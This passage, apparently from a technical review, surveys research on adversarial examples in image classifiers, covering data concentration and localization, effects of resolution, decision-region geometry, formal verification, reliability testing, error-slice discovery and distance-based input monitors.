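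Shafahi and colleagues used enlarged digits to separate the effect of dimension from the effect of density. They replaced every pixel of an MNIST digit with a block of b × b identical pixels, which multiplies the number of dimensions by b² and the image's Euclidean length by b. They proved that if some classifier for the small digits is robust to changes of length ε, then some classifier for the large digits is equally robust to changes of length bε, and vice versa. The classifier for large digits averages each block and then applies the classifier for small digits, which works because averaging shrinks any change to at most 1/b of its length.

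Added dimensions therefore make no fundamental difference here, because the peak density rises just fast enough to cancel their effect. After adversarial training, each doubling of the image width doubled the change that the network could withstand, as the theorem allows. Networks with ordinary training did not achieve this robustness and were much easier to fool on the enlarged digits. CIFAR-10 images were far easier to attack than digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, although both have a little over 3,000 dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this partly to the greater variety of the photographs, which lowers U.

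### When a robust classifier can exist

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, turned the question around and asked what the data must be like for a robust classifier to exist. Their answer is that at least one class must put nearly all its probability into a very small volume. More exactly, if a classifier errs on at most a share δ of inputs under changes of length ε, then some class has a set S that contains at least 1 − δ of its probability and satisfies

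volume(S) ≤ C · exp(−nε)

where n is the number of dimensions and C is the volume that the classifier assigns to that class. They scale the inputs to fit in a ball of radius 1. If all K classes are equally common, every class must have such a set, with Kδ in place of δ.

Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional shape is close to its surface. Suppose a classifier assigns a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions to one class, and an attacker can move inputs by 0.01. The safe inputs form a ball of radius 0.99, which has 0.99³⁰⁷² ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the original volume. The classifier is robust only if nearly all the images of the class are inside this smaller ball.

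The condition is weak when C is large. For example, if 95% of the inputs are dogs, a classifier that always answers "dog" is right 95% of the time under any attack, no matter how thinly the dog inputs are spread out.

Two classes could occupy the same small set, so small volume alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be mostly separated. If each class k has a set Sₖ containing at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most a share γ of each class lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets, then some classifier errs on at most a share δ + γ of inputs under attack. This classifier assigns label k to every point within ε of Sₖ, except where these enlarged sets overlap.

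One of their examples has inputs on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1. The inputs of one class surround a point P, at distances spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The first class has unbounded density at P, so the corresponding bound for spheres is vacuous. A flat cut at distance 0.1 separates the classes, and an attacker who can move inputs by 0.01 fools it on only about 10% of the class around P and almost none of the other class, since most of the sphere is far from P.

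In these examples, robustness is possible because each class is surrounded by a wide region without data, which the classifier can assign to the nearest class. The high codimension of photographs also makes their volume tiny. Like the nearest-neighbour theorem, these results count against the simplest form of claim (a).

The word "concentration" can cause confusion, because the 2023 paper used it for data packed into a small volume, while concentration of measure is about how quickly a set grows when it is expanded. Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, renamed the small-volume property "localization". They illustrated the difference with data spread evenly over a cube. Shrinking the cube localizes the data more, but doesn't change the concentration of measure if distance is the number of pixels that differ.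 They also extended the theory to attackers who may change a few pixels by any amount. People can recognise an ImageNet photograph after such changes, which implies that ImageNet is localized, though nobody knows how strongly.

### What measurements of real images show

Researchers have also estimated the concentration of real images directly. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, considered flat cuts through the space of CIFAR-10 images that leave a small, fixed share of them on one side, which stands for the errors of an imperfect classifier. They searched for the cut with the fewest other images within 8/255 of the error side. The best cut they found left more than 93% of the images farther away than that, compared with about 82% in the best earlier estimate. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019),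 which introduced the general method, had already found a large gap between the robustness that such estimates allow and the robustness of the best networks.

So the distribution of CIFAR-10 images doesn't force a classifier that makes some errors to have an error close to most images. However, the 93% is not a prediction of what a classifier could achieve. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) objects that this kind of estimate ignores the labels. The images on one side of a flat cut can include ones that no reasonable classifier would get wrong, while the real errors may be scattered among images that are hard to tell apart.

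Proofs that a robust classifier exists also leave open whether training can find it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, concludes that concentration of measure probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. It describes problems in which a robust classifier exists and enough examples would identify it, but no efficient algorithm that uses only statistical averages over the data can find it. In such problems, a weak region can persist even though the data contain enough information to remove it.

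*The Price of Robustness* (2026) describes a theorem that a network must be very sensitive to small changes in its input if it fits its training set and has only about as many weights as training examples. The proof relies on a similar assumption, that the data have the concentration property. The theorem covers only networks that are small for the amount of data, so it doesn't show that larger ones must be sensitive.

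### More pixels, less volume

CIFAR-10 has only one resolution, so it can't show how localization changes with dimension. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this by shrinking large images to several sizes, which kept their content the same. The images were photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, photographs of 30 kinds of food, and artificial images that a classifier had to trace to one of ten image generators.

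To estimate the volume of a class, they enclosed all its images in a box. The sides of the box followed the principal components of the class, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then computed a localization rate:

λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n

A rate of 0 means the box is as large as the whole cube. At a rate of λ, the geometric mean of the box's side lengths is e^(−λ). For vegetable seeds, the mean rate across classes rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels a side to 2.91 at 96, so the average side length shrank from 0.45 to 0.05. The rate rose from 0.82 to 2.27 for food and from 1.28 to 2.70 for the artificial images.

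At these values, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues is uninformative about realistic attacks. If γ is the mean squared change per value, then ε² = nγ. With a peak density of at least 1/volume, the bound can be informative only if πγ is at least about as large as λ. At λ = 0.80, the attacker would have to change values by about half of the full colour scale. The attacks in the study needed mean squared changes of about a ten-thousandth to a millionth, or less.

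The volume estimates depend heavily on artificial variation in the images. A box in n dimensions has zero volume unless the class has more than n images, so images of 96 by 96 pixels, with 27,648 values each, require more than 27,648 images per class. The vegetable seed dataset has only 300 photographs per class, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made 100 altered versions of each by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it, which gave 30,000 images per class. They describe this as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of the class. Many of the box's sides may therefore measure variation in the alterations rather than in the seeds.

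The number of images per dimension also fell from about ten at the lowest resolution to barely more than one at the highest. This makes the narrowest directions look narrower than they are. For independent images with normally distributed variation, the effect would add roughly 0.4 to the rate, a small part of the observed rise of 2.1. But altered copies of the same 300 photographs aren't independent, so the real effect could be larger. Some increase is expected regardless of the number of images, because neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution rises. The exact rates are uncertain, but they would have to be wrong by several orders of magnitude for the bound to work.

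### More pixels, easier attacks

Networks became easier to fool at higher resolutions, whereas they should have become harder to fool if localization were enough for robustness. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained four network designs at four resolutions, each with no defence, JPEG compression, a denoising step or adversarial training, for a total of 192 networks across the three datasets. For each network, they measured the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

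The table gives the result for the most robust network at each resolution, converted to a typical change per value in steps of 255.

| Pixels per side | Vegetable seeds | Food | Artificial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 128 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 256 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 400 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.5 |

The mean squared change fell by a factor of about 6 for food, 15 for vegetable seeds and more than 20 for the artificial images as resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels a side. Some of the drop for vegetable seeds occurred because the most robust network's design varied with resolution. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50 tested at all four resolutions, the change fell by a factor of 5.6.

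With more pixels, attacks needed a smaller change to each pixel, but the total Euclidean length of the change grew by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6, depending on the dataset. On digits enlarged by copying pixels, a classifier as robust as the theorem allows would withstand a change 6.25 times as long. The networks fell well short of that, so the extra pixels gave attackers an advantage that training didn't remove.

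Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the combination of geometry and data or the design of neural networks. The number of training images may also matter, since it stayed the same while the dimension rose 39-fold. In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, robustness after such an increase would require about six times as many examples.

There is some evidence that weak regions can have a cause unrelated to the training data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist for convolutional networks, the usual design for images, when their weights are random. These networks haven't been trained, so gaps in a training set can't be the cause. The theorem doesn't cover trained networks, but it shows that training starts from a network that is already sensitive to small changes in its input.

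Attackers can also choose which wrong answer the classifier gives without changing the image much more. For vegetable seeds, forcing a particular class required 3.8 times the mean squared change of an ordinary attack at 64 pixels a side, but only 2.3 times at 400. The ratio also fell for food, while for the artificial images it fell at first and then rose to 3.9. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues proved that the extra change needed vanishes as the dimension grows, but their proof assumes a limited peak density, which their own measurements contradict. Even so, the results suggest that an ordinary photograph of one seed lies near the regions of many other classes.

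### The classifier's own regions

The images that a network confidently assigns to a class vary in far more dimensions than photographs of that class, as Salvatore and colleagues found. To collect such images, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network's confidence in a chosen label passed 90%. From many such images they computed the participation ratio, a measure of how many directions the images vary in:

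PR = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

Here λⱼ is the variance of the images along their j-th principal component. The ratio is 3 for three directions with variances of 1, 1 and 1, and about 2 if the variances are 1, 1 and 0.01.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. An estimate for the photographs based on the distances between neighbouring images gave about 20. On ImageNet, the images that an ordinary network classified confidently varied in more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for the photographs.

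Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region this large is close to every image, so that an attacker can easily reach it. In their toy model the region is an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions, and the expected squared distance from a random image to it is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. Each dimension in which the region does not extend adds 1/6 to the squared distance. In their simulation with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a region of few dimensions to about 50 for one that extended in all of them. A squared distance of 50 is still a distance of about 7, whereas a budget of 8/255 allows a Euclidean change of at most 1.74. The toy model therefore explains the direction of the effect, but not why attacks can be so small.

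The measurements on real networks are stronger evidence. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, robust accuracy rose as the dimension of the regions fell, and noise images were farther from the smaller regions. The most robust networks had participation ratios of about 250, still about 25 times the ratio for real photographs. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, a few classes had ratios of 80 to 140, and some of the images the search produced for them looked like deer, dogs and horses. Nearly all images from the other networks and classes looked like noise.

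### Does starting from noise inflate the measure?

Random noise varies equally in all 3,072 dimensions. If a network's "cat" region passes close to every noise image, the search only has to move each image slightly, and the resulting images still vary in nearly all the dimensions. In that case, a ratio of 3,060 may show little more than that the region is close to noise. It wouldn't show how the region is shaped around photographs, where adversarial examples are.

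Salvatore and colleagues addressed part of this worry by starting the search from photographs of other classes. Networks whose regions were far from noise also had them far from photographs, though the photographs were consistently a little closer. This check supports their use of noise to measure distance, but it doesn't cover the number of dimensions.

In an earlier study, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) measured the dimension without noise. They took a training image from another class, drew a random flat subspace through it, and searched only within that subspace for images that the network confidently gave the chosen label. In D dimensions, two flat surfaces generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least D. If the search starts to succeed when the subspace has d dimensions, the region of such images therefore has an effective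 dimension of about D − d. This effective dimension was above 3,000 for all ten CIFAR-10 classes. They also found that the choice of starting images made no difference, so noise alone can't explain the high dimensions.

The earlier study, however, found that more accurate networks, and networks that coped better with blurred or noisy images, had higher-dimensional regions. The two findings may both be right, because resistance to blur is different from resistance to attacks and the studies measure dimension differently. But together they don't support a general rule that lower-dimensional regions are better.

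The 90% threshold may also explain some of the trend across the 18 networks. Ordinary networks are usually more than 95% confident in their correct answers on CIFAR-10, so the threshold includes most of the photographs they classify correctly. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident, so the threshold picks out images they classify more confidently than a normal photograph. This set may be narrower simply because it is more extreme.

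A high-dimensional region isn't necessarily a problem. In Tanay and Griffin's example, the right half of each image is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier gives half the cube of possible images to each class, so both regions extend in every dimension, yet no small change to an image in either class can fool it. Robustness depends on whether the region of one class comes close to the images of another. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that robustness is impossible without lower-dimensional regions, but their evidence shows only that the two occurred together in the networks they tested.

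### Boundaries around individual test images

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, chose 100 CIFAR-10 test images that their networks classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the shortest change that caused an error, then for the shortest such change perpendicular to the first, and so on until they had 50 perpendicular directions.

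The table shows how many of the 100 images could become misclassified after a change of a given Euclidean length along the 1st, 5th and 10th of these directions. The counts follow from the accuracies that Paiton and colleagues published for one ordinary network and one adversarially trained to resist changes of length 0.5.

| Length | Ordinary: 1st | Ordinary: 5th | Ordinary: 10th | Adversarially trained: 1st | Adversarially trained: 5th | Adversarially trained: 10th |
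|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 17 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 92 | 89 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 28 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 85 | 81 |

For the ordinary network, a change of length 0.25 is almost as effective along the tenth direction as along the first. To test the space between these directions, Paiton and colleagues tried 100 random mixtures of them for each image. The distance to an error generally grew slowly and smoothly as they added more directions, although in a few cases the boundary was much farther away between two directions than along either. They could use only the mixtures whose boundary point was a valid image, at least 40% for the ordinary network and 60% for the adversarially trained one.

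This is strong evidence against Szegedy and colleagues' view that errors lie in scattered pockets, and it agrees with Liu and Wei, who inferred that errors form a continuous region. Only a small part of random noise lies along these 50 directions out of 3,072, so a network can be wrong throughout such a region and still classify noisy photographs correctly.

The training method affected the distance to the boundary much more than the network's design or its accuracy on unaltered images. The ordinary and adversarially trained networks started from the same CIFAR-10 photographs, so an image has the same neighbours in the training set for both. The training data alone therefore can't explain why a change of length 0.5 fooled the ordinary network on all 100 images and the adversarially trained one on 28.

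For perturbations of this length, a map of weak images could be useful only for the adversarially trained network, which fails on some images and withstands the perturbation on others.

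## How can training data guide the search for failures before deployment?

Before releasing a classifier, a developer can test only a tiny share of the inputs it might receive. Labelled data help the developer choose which inputs to test by showing which ones are common and where a single label should apply. Researchers have built test procedures on both kinds of information.

### Proving that a region has one label

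An attack that finds no error proves little, because a better attack might succeed. A verifier is a program that tries to prove mathematically that a network makes no error anywhere in a given region. Someone has to choose the region, and Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *DeepSafe*, used labelled data to do so. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Group the labelled inputs with k-means, a standard method that assigns each input to the closest of several centres. Start with as many groups as there are labels.
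2. Split every group that contains more than one label in the same way, and repeat until each group has a single label.
3. Draw a ball around each group's centre, with a radius r equal to the average distance of its members from the centre. Rank the groups by n/r, where n is the number of members, and keep the densest.
4. For each wrong label, ask the verifier whether any point in the ball scores at least as high for that label as for the right one.

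The verifier, called Reluplex, proves that no such point exists, finds one and returns it as a counterexample, or runs out of time. If it rules out every wrong label, the network is right throughout the searched region, including at points that no dataset contains. Ruling out only some labels can still be useful. A developer might accept a classifier that sometimes mistakes a green light for a yellow one, as long as it never mistakes red for green.

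Gopinath and colleagues tested a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The network takes five numbers, such as the distance and angle to another aircraft, and chooses one of five instructions, such as a strong left turn. The procedure divided about 2.66 million labelled inputs into 7,246 clusters, and the verifier had up to 12 hours for each of the 40 densest. Of the 36 with published outcomes, it proved 18 safe from every wrong label and 9 safe from some, ran out of time on 3, and found counterexamples in 6. In two of the six, the counterexamples disappeared when the researchers allowed only realistic combinations of heading and speed. Experts on the system accepted the counterexamples in the other four as genuine errors but considered them unimportant borderline cases.

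The proofs cover only about 5% of each ball's volume. The researchers formed these clusters with Euclidean distance, which Reluplex can't handle, so it searched only the region where the absolute differences from the centre, summed over the five inputs, are at most r.

On MNIST digits, the verifier found counterexamples in each of the ten densest clusters. In eight clusters it found one for every wrong label, and in the other two it found one for all but one wrong label. The radius limits the total change over all 784 pixels, so a radius of 20, for example, would let 20 pixels change from black to white. A counterexample therefore isn't always a slight alteration, and a person has to check that it still shows the original digit, as the researchers did.

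Proofs of this kind were feasible only for small networks. Gopinath and colleagues describe the aircraft network as having eight hidden layers of 300 units each, although 300 is probably the total across all layers. Even with 300 units per layer, the network would have only about 630,000 weights, compared with up to 316 million in the CIFAR-10 networks of Bartoldson and colleagues.

The procedure skips sparse clusters because the true label might change between their few examples. If the network disagreed with the cluster's label, nobody would know which was wrong. Testing is generally harder where data are scarce because the tester often lacks the right answer as well as the examples. Of the 60,000 MNIST images, 3,029 each ended up alone in a cluster. Gopinath and colleagues suggested that isolated examples might show where training data are missing, and that networks might be weak near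 the edges of clusters, but they left both ideas for later work.

### Weighting failures by how often they will occur

Software engineers call the distribution of inputs that a program will receive in use its operational profile. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, used it to estimate the probability λ that a classifier will get its next input wrong. They divided the input space into small cells and computed

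λ = Σ pᵢ · fᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and fᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the classifier gets wrong.

Suppose there are only two cells. Cell A receives 90% of inputs and has a failure rate of 0.1%, while cell B receives 10% and has a failure rate of 5%. Then

λ = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059

About 85% of the expected failures occur in cell B, although it receives few inputs. If B received only 1% of inputs and A the other 99%, about a third of the expected failures would occur in B. In both cases, a developer would test A first if they looked only at density, and B first if they looked only at failure rates.

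Zhao and colleagues estimated each pᵢ by applying kernel density estimation to data they assumed to be typical of use. Training data may not be typical, because developers often balance the classes. Each cell is smaller than the smallest distance between examples with different labels, so it should have a single true label. The researchers estimated fᵢ by running the classifier on random points in the cell.

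Cells without any examples have no known label, so Zhao and colleagues gave each one the label the classifier chose most often there. If the classifier gives the same wrong answer throughout an empty cell, its estimated failure rate there is zero, so the method can miss the failures that a search of sparse regions is meant to find. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that assuming these labels are correct is a strong assumption, and suggest having people label the worst regions.

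The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Splitting each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 dimensions in two would give 2³⁰⁷² cells. For images, the researchers therefore used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers (8 for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10). They divided this smaller space into cells, tested only the most probable ones, and measured failures on randomly altered images from each.

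| Data | Cells tested | Seconds per cell | Ordinary test error | Average cell failure rate | Weighted failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 62,500 | 0.04 | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| MNIST | 170,000 | 0.43 | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 23,000 | 6.74 | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

At these speeds, the tests would take about 42 minutes for the square, 20 hours for MNIST and 43 hours for CIFAR-10 if run one after another.

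The last two columns also give evidence on whether failures lie where data are sparse. If they do, weighting by probability should lower the failure rate. On MNIST, weighting lowered the rate by about two thirds, although the rate would also fall if the tested cells held only part of the total probability. On CIFAR-10, weighting made almost no difference. In the square, it raised the rate because the boundary between the classes runs through the densest part of the data.

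### What random sampling misses

A cell can have an estimated failure rate of almost zero and still contain adversarial examples close to every input. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, worked out how rarely random alterations find them. Suppose an input is at distance ε from a flat decision boundary, and a tester adds noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ around it. In n dimensions, the probability that the noise crosses the boundary is at most

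½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

For a CIFAR-10 image, with n = 3,072, random noise up to five times as long as the shortest attack has a probability of at most 3 × 10⁻²⁸ of crossing the decision boundary. For noise up to ten times as long, the probability is at most about one in ten million. These probabilities are small because very little of the noise points towards the boundary.

Sutton and colleagues compared directed attacks with random noise on real images. They trained a separate network for each pair of classes in CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and German traffic signs, and used published networks for ImageNet. For each image on which an attack fooled the network, they also tried 2,000 random alterations, up to a fixed multiple of the attack's length. The noise columns show the share of these images that the network misclassified after at least one random alteration.

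| Test images | Fooled by attack | Noise up to 2× | Noise up to 5× | Noise up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.0% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

At ten times the attack's length, noise succeeded on CIFAR-10 far more often than it could with a flat boundary, so the boundaries of real networks must curve in ways that make them easier for noise to cross. Even so, a tester who relied on noise of twice the attack's length would have concluded that almost every image was safe. The bound also requires the input to be some distance from the boundary. Sutton and colleagues constructed a case in which typical inputs lie closer to the boundary as the dimension grows, and random noise does find errors in that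 case.

Training on noisy images hardly reduced the networks' vulnerability on CIFAR-10, and it lowered their accuracy considerably. The attacks fooled the networks on 91.9% of CIFAR-10 training images, about as often as on images outside the training set.

### Choosing where to start an attack

A directed search finds more failures than adding noise does, but each search takes time and needs a starting input. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) argued for starting from inputs that users are likely to supply. They cite an old finding that about a third of the bugs in ordinary software would take 5,000 years of normal use to appear, so time spent on them hardly improves reliability. They proposed a loop in which the developer estimates the operational profile, picks likely starting inputs, searches around them, retrains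 the network on the failures found, and measures reliability again. They limited the proposal to natural disturbances because an attacker's choices are hard to describe with a probability distribution.

*Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) puts much of this into practice. They compressed the images with a variational autoencoder, estimated the density of each one in the compressed space, and gave each a vulnerability score computed from the network without attacking it. They ranked the images by density times vulnerability, which resembles the product pᵢ · fᵢ, and ran a genetic algorithm around each of the top-ranked images. The algorithm repeatedly combined and changed candidate images, keeping those that raised the loss. Once most candidates fooled the network, it also favoured those that looked most like the original.

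The chosen starting images had 3.5 to 12 times the average density of random ones, depending on the dataset. On MNIST, starting from them raised the success rate from 42.2% to 78.5% for PGD, a standard gradient attack, and from 20.8% to 67.6% for the genetic algorithm. On CIFAR-10, both methods already succeeded from every random starting image, so a better choice couldn't raise the success rate. The genetic algorithm's changes were less visible than PGD's there, but it took about 70 times as long.

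This comparison varied density and vulnerability together, so the gain on MNIST may have come entirely from the vulnerability score. Another result from Huang and colleagues suggests that density contributed little. They also selected images by surprise adequacy, which is higher for inputs that the network represents differently from its training examples. These images had only 29% to 55% of the density of random ones, but their estimated robustness to random alterations was almost the same as that of random images on all five datasets. This is only weak evidence against claim (b), because resistance to random alterations is a poor guide to resistance to attacks.

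A developer can test dense regions first or start by attacking the inputs farthest from the training data, depending on the aim. Testing dense regions first makes sense when the aim is to reduce failures in ordinary use, because a failure on a common kind of input will recur often. Testing sparse regions makes more sense when a developer wants to know what new data to collect, or expects rare conditions to become common after release, as when a car trained in a sunny city is sold in a foggy one. People will usually have to label the new test inputs from sparse regions.

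Neither order suits a security test, because an attacker can choose a rare starting input as easily as a common one. The tester should look for the inputs that are easiest to attack, however likely they are in normal use.

### Finding groups of ordinary errors

Slice discovery looks for groups of similar inputs, called slices, on which a network makes unusually many errors. These errors are measured on unaltered images, so a slice with no errors can still be vulnerable to attack. Slice discovery uses validation data (labelled examples kept out of training) because a network usually fits its training examples too well to make informative mistakes on them.

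Putting all the errors into one group would give the highest possible error rate but wouldn't explain anything. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, therefore looked for images that have high losses and also resemble each other. They embedded the validation images with CLIP and linked each image to its nearest neighbours. They then gave each image a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 so as to maximise

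Σ wᵢ · lᵢ + c · Σ Σ wᵢ · wⱼ · qᵢⱼ

where lᵢ is the loss on image i, qᵢⱼ is 1 if image j is among the nearest neighbours of image i and 0 otherwise, and c sets the importance of resemblance. A limit on the sum of the weights keeps the slice small, and the images with the largest weights form the slice.

Suppose ten scattered images have a loss of 3 each and no links between them, so their score is 30. Ten other images have a loss of 2 each, but each is linked to four others in the group, so their score is 20 + 40c. The second group scores higher if c is above 0.25.

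Yu and colleagues tested the method on a benchmark of 886 trained networks with known weak slices. When the weak slice was a kind of image that is rare in the data, an average of 61.1% of the method's ten top-ranked images belonged to it, compared with 52.5% for the best earlier method. The method also outperformed earlier methods when the weakness came from a misleading correlation or wrong labels.

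The researchers then applied the method to networks whose weaknesses nobody had listed. One was trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. It was right about 76.4% of the blond people but only 33.8% of those in the discovered slice, and a sample from the slice showed only men. Yu and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to associate blond hair with women. For a network that locates pedestrians in street scenes, the images sampled from the slice were all taken at night. In both cases a person had to look at the images to work out what they had in common.

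In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) started from the descriptions instead. A safety expert lists the properties that matter, such as a pedestrian's age or clothing colour, or whether something partly hides them. CLIP labels each image with these properties, and a search program finds the properties, alone or in pairs, that go with the most errors. Every slice therefore has a description, but the method can't find weaknesses involving unlisted properties.

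CLIP's labels are sometimes wrong, which mixes other images into a slice and can hide its errors. Gannamaneni and colleagues checked 60 images by hand for each label to estimate how often it was right. If e₁ is the error rate among images labelled as having a property, e₀ is the rate among the others, and a₁ and a₀ are the shares of these labels that are right, the corrected error rate is

(e₁ · a₀ − e₀ · (1 − a₁)) / (a₁ + a₀ − 1)

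Suppose the network errs on 30% of images labelled "hat" and 4% of those labelled "no hat", and that 70% of the "hat" labels and 95% of the "no hat" labels are right. Correcting for the wrong labels gives an error rate of 42% for people with hats. This correction assumes that the network's errors don't depend on CLIP's labelling mistakes, and the researchers found that this isn't always true.

One test of the method used a network that was supposed to recognise the people in CelebA as people. The network was right for 94.4% of the photographs, but many of its errors were on people wearing hats. Based on CelebA's human-made labels for hats and sex, the true error rate for women in hats was 69%. The estimate from CLIP's labels alone was 38%, and the correction raised it to 61%. For beardless people in hats, however, the corrected estimate was too high, at 69% compared with a true rate of 51%.

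A weak slice isn't always short of training data, as the photographs of people in hats also show. The network often labelled them "artifact", probably because it focused on the hat. In the version of ImageNet used to train it, "artifact" and "person" are separate classes, and a photograph of a person with an object can belong to either. Adding more photographs of people in hats would not remove that ambiguity. To find out whether a slice is weak because training data is scarce, a developer would have to count the matching training images and test whether adding more helps.

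### Do the data add anything to the network's own behaviour?

A developer with full access to a network may be able to predict how hard an input is to attack from the network's response to tiny changes in that input, without any training data. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (Xu, Wang and Lu, 2026) tested this on a network that detects pedestrians, using attacks that make a person undetectable. The network is an object detector, not a classifier, but attacks on both have to push a score across a threshold.

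Let g be the margin by which the score exceeds the threshold (measured in logarithms), b the steepness with which this margin falls in the most harmful direction, and κ the curvature in that direction. Xu and colleagues estimate the distance to the threshold as

r = 2g / (b + √(b² − 2κg))

With g = 1, b = 2 and no curvature, r is 0.5. With κ = 1.5, the slope flattens along the way and r rises to about 0.67. The calculation takes far less time than an attack because it needs only the gradient and one measurement of curvature.

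Across images of street scenes, the rank correlation between this estimate and the number of steps PGD needed was 0.975, where 1 means that both rank the images in the same order. Some of this agreement is expected, because PGD follows the gradient in steps of a fixed size, which makes the number of steps almost a measure of distance. For a different attack, whose objective is less closely tied to the estimate, the correlation was 0.607.

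The estimate also helped to divide a limited amount of computation among images. Giving more PGD steps to images with higher estimates raised the overall share of images that fooled the detector by 5.78 percentage points compared with assigning the same numbers of steps at random, and by 3.45 points compared with an equal split. On a second, harder dataset, this allocation did 0.41 points worse than an equal split.

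Xu and colleagues did not compare their estimate with any score based on training data, but Huang and colleagues had made a related comparison when designing their vulnerability score. They measured how strongly each of two candidates correlated with estimated robustness to random alterations. The first was the size of the loss gradient at the image, which requires only the network and the image's label. The second was the smallest difference between the network's output for the image and its output for any example with another label, which also requires other labelled examples. The output difference correlated more strongly than the gradient on CIFAR-10 (0.67 against 0.60) and CelebA (0.73 against 0.64), while the gradient correlated more strongly on MNIST (0.63 against 0.56). The differences on the other two datasets were not significant.

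On two of the five datasets, labelled data therefore added information about the position of the other classes, but not about the density of examples around the image. This fits the guarantee that Hagai and Weiss proved for the nearest-neighbour classifier, which also depends on the distance to other classes. To test density directly, one could predict the number of attack steps from the local estimate alone, then see whether adding density improves the prediction. Even if it didn't, a developer would still need data earlier, to choose which images to examine, because a local estimate can be computed only for an image that already exists.

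## Can distance from the training data warn of failures in use?

Once a classifier is in use, a monitor can measure how far each new input lies from the training data and raise an alarm when the distance is unusual. These monitors catch most images from attacks not designed to evade them, but a theorem suggests that catching every attack is nearly as hard as building a robust classifier. When inputs change by accident, distance gives only weak warning of failures.

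### From a score to an alarm

To turn a score into an alarm, a developer computes it for clean inputs kept out of training and picks a threshold that few of their scores exceed. With 1,000 clean inputs, a threshold just below the 50th-highest score gives a false-alarm rate of about 5%. The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs that score above the same threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed attacks.

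A detector with a high AUROC can still have a modest detection rate. Suppose the scores of clean inputs follow a bell curve, and the scores of adversarial inputs follow the same curve moved up by two standard deviations. The AUROC is then 92%, but a threshold with 5% false alarms detects 64% of adversarial inputs, and one with 1% false alarms detects 37%. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, because it is the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random clean one.

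The value of an alarm also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is adversarial, and a detector flags 95% of adversarial inputs and 5% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 adversarial inputs and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 2%, are correct.

For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%. With only 1,000 clean inputs, the single highest score would determine the threshold for that rate, so the developer needs many more. This problem is easy to miss in laboratory tests because they usually contain about as many adversarial images as clean ones. With equal numbers, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

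### Detectors tested on fixed attacks

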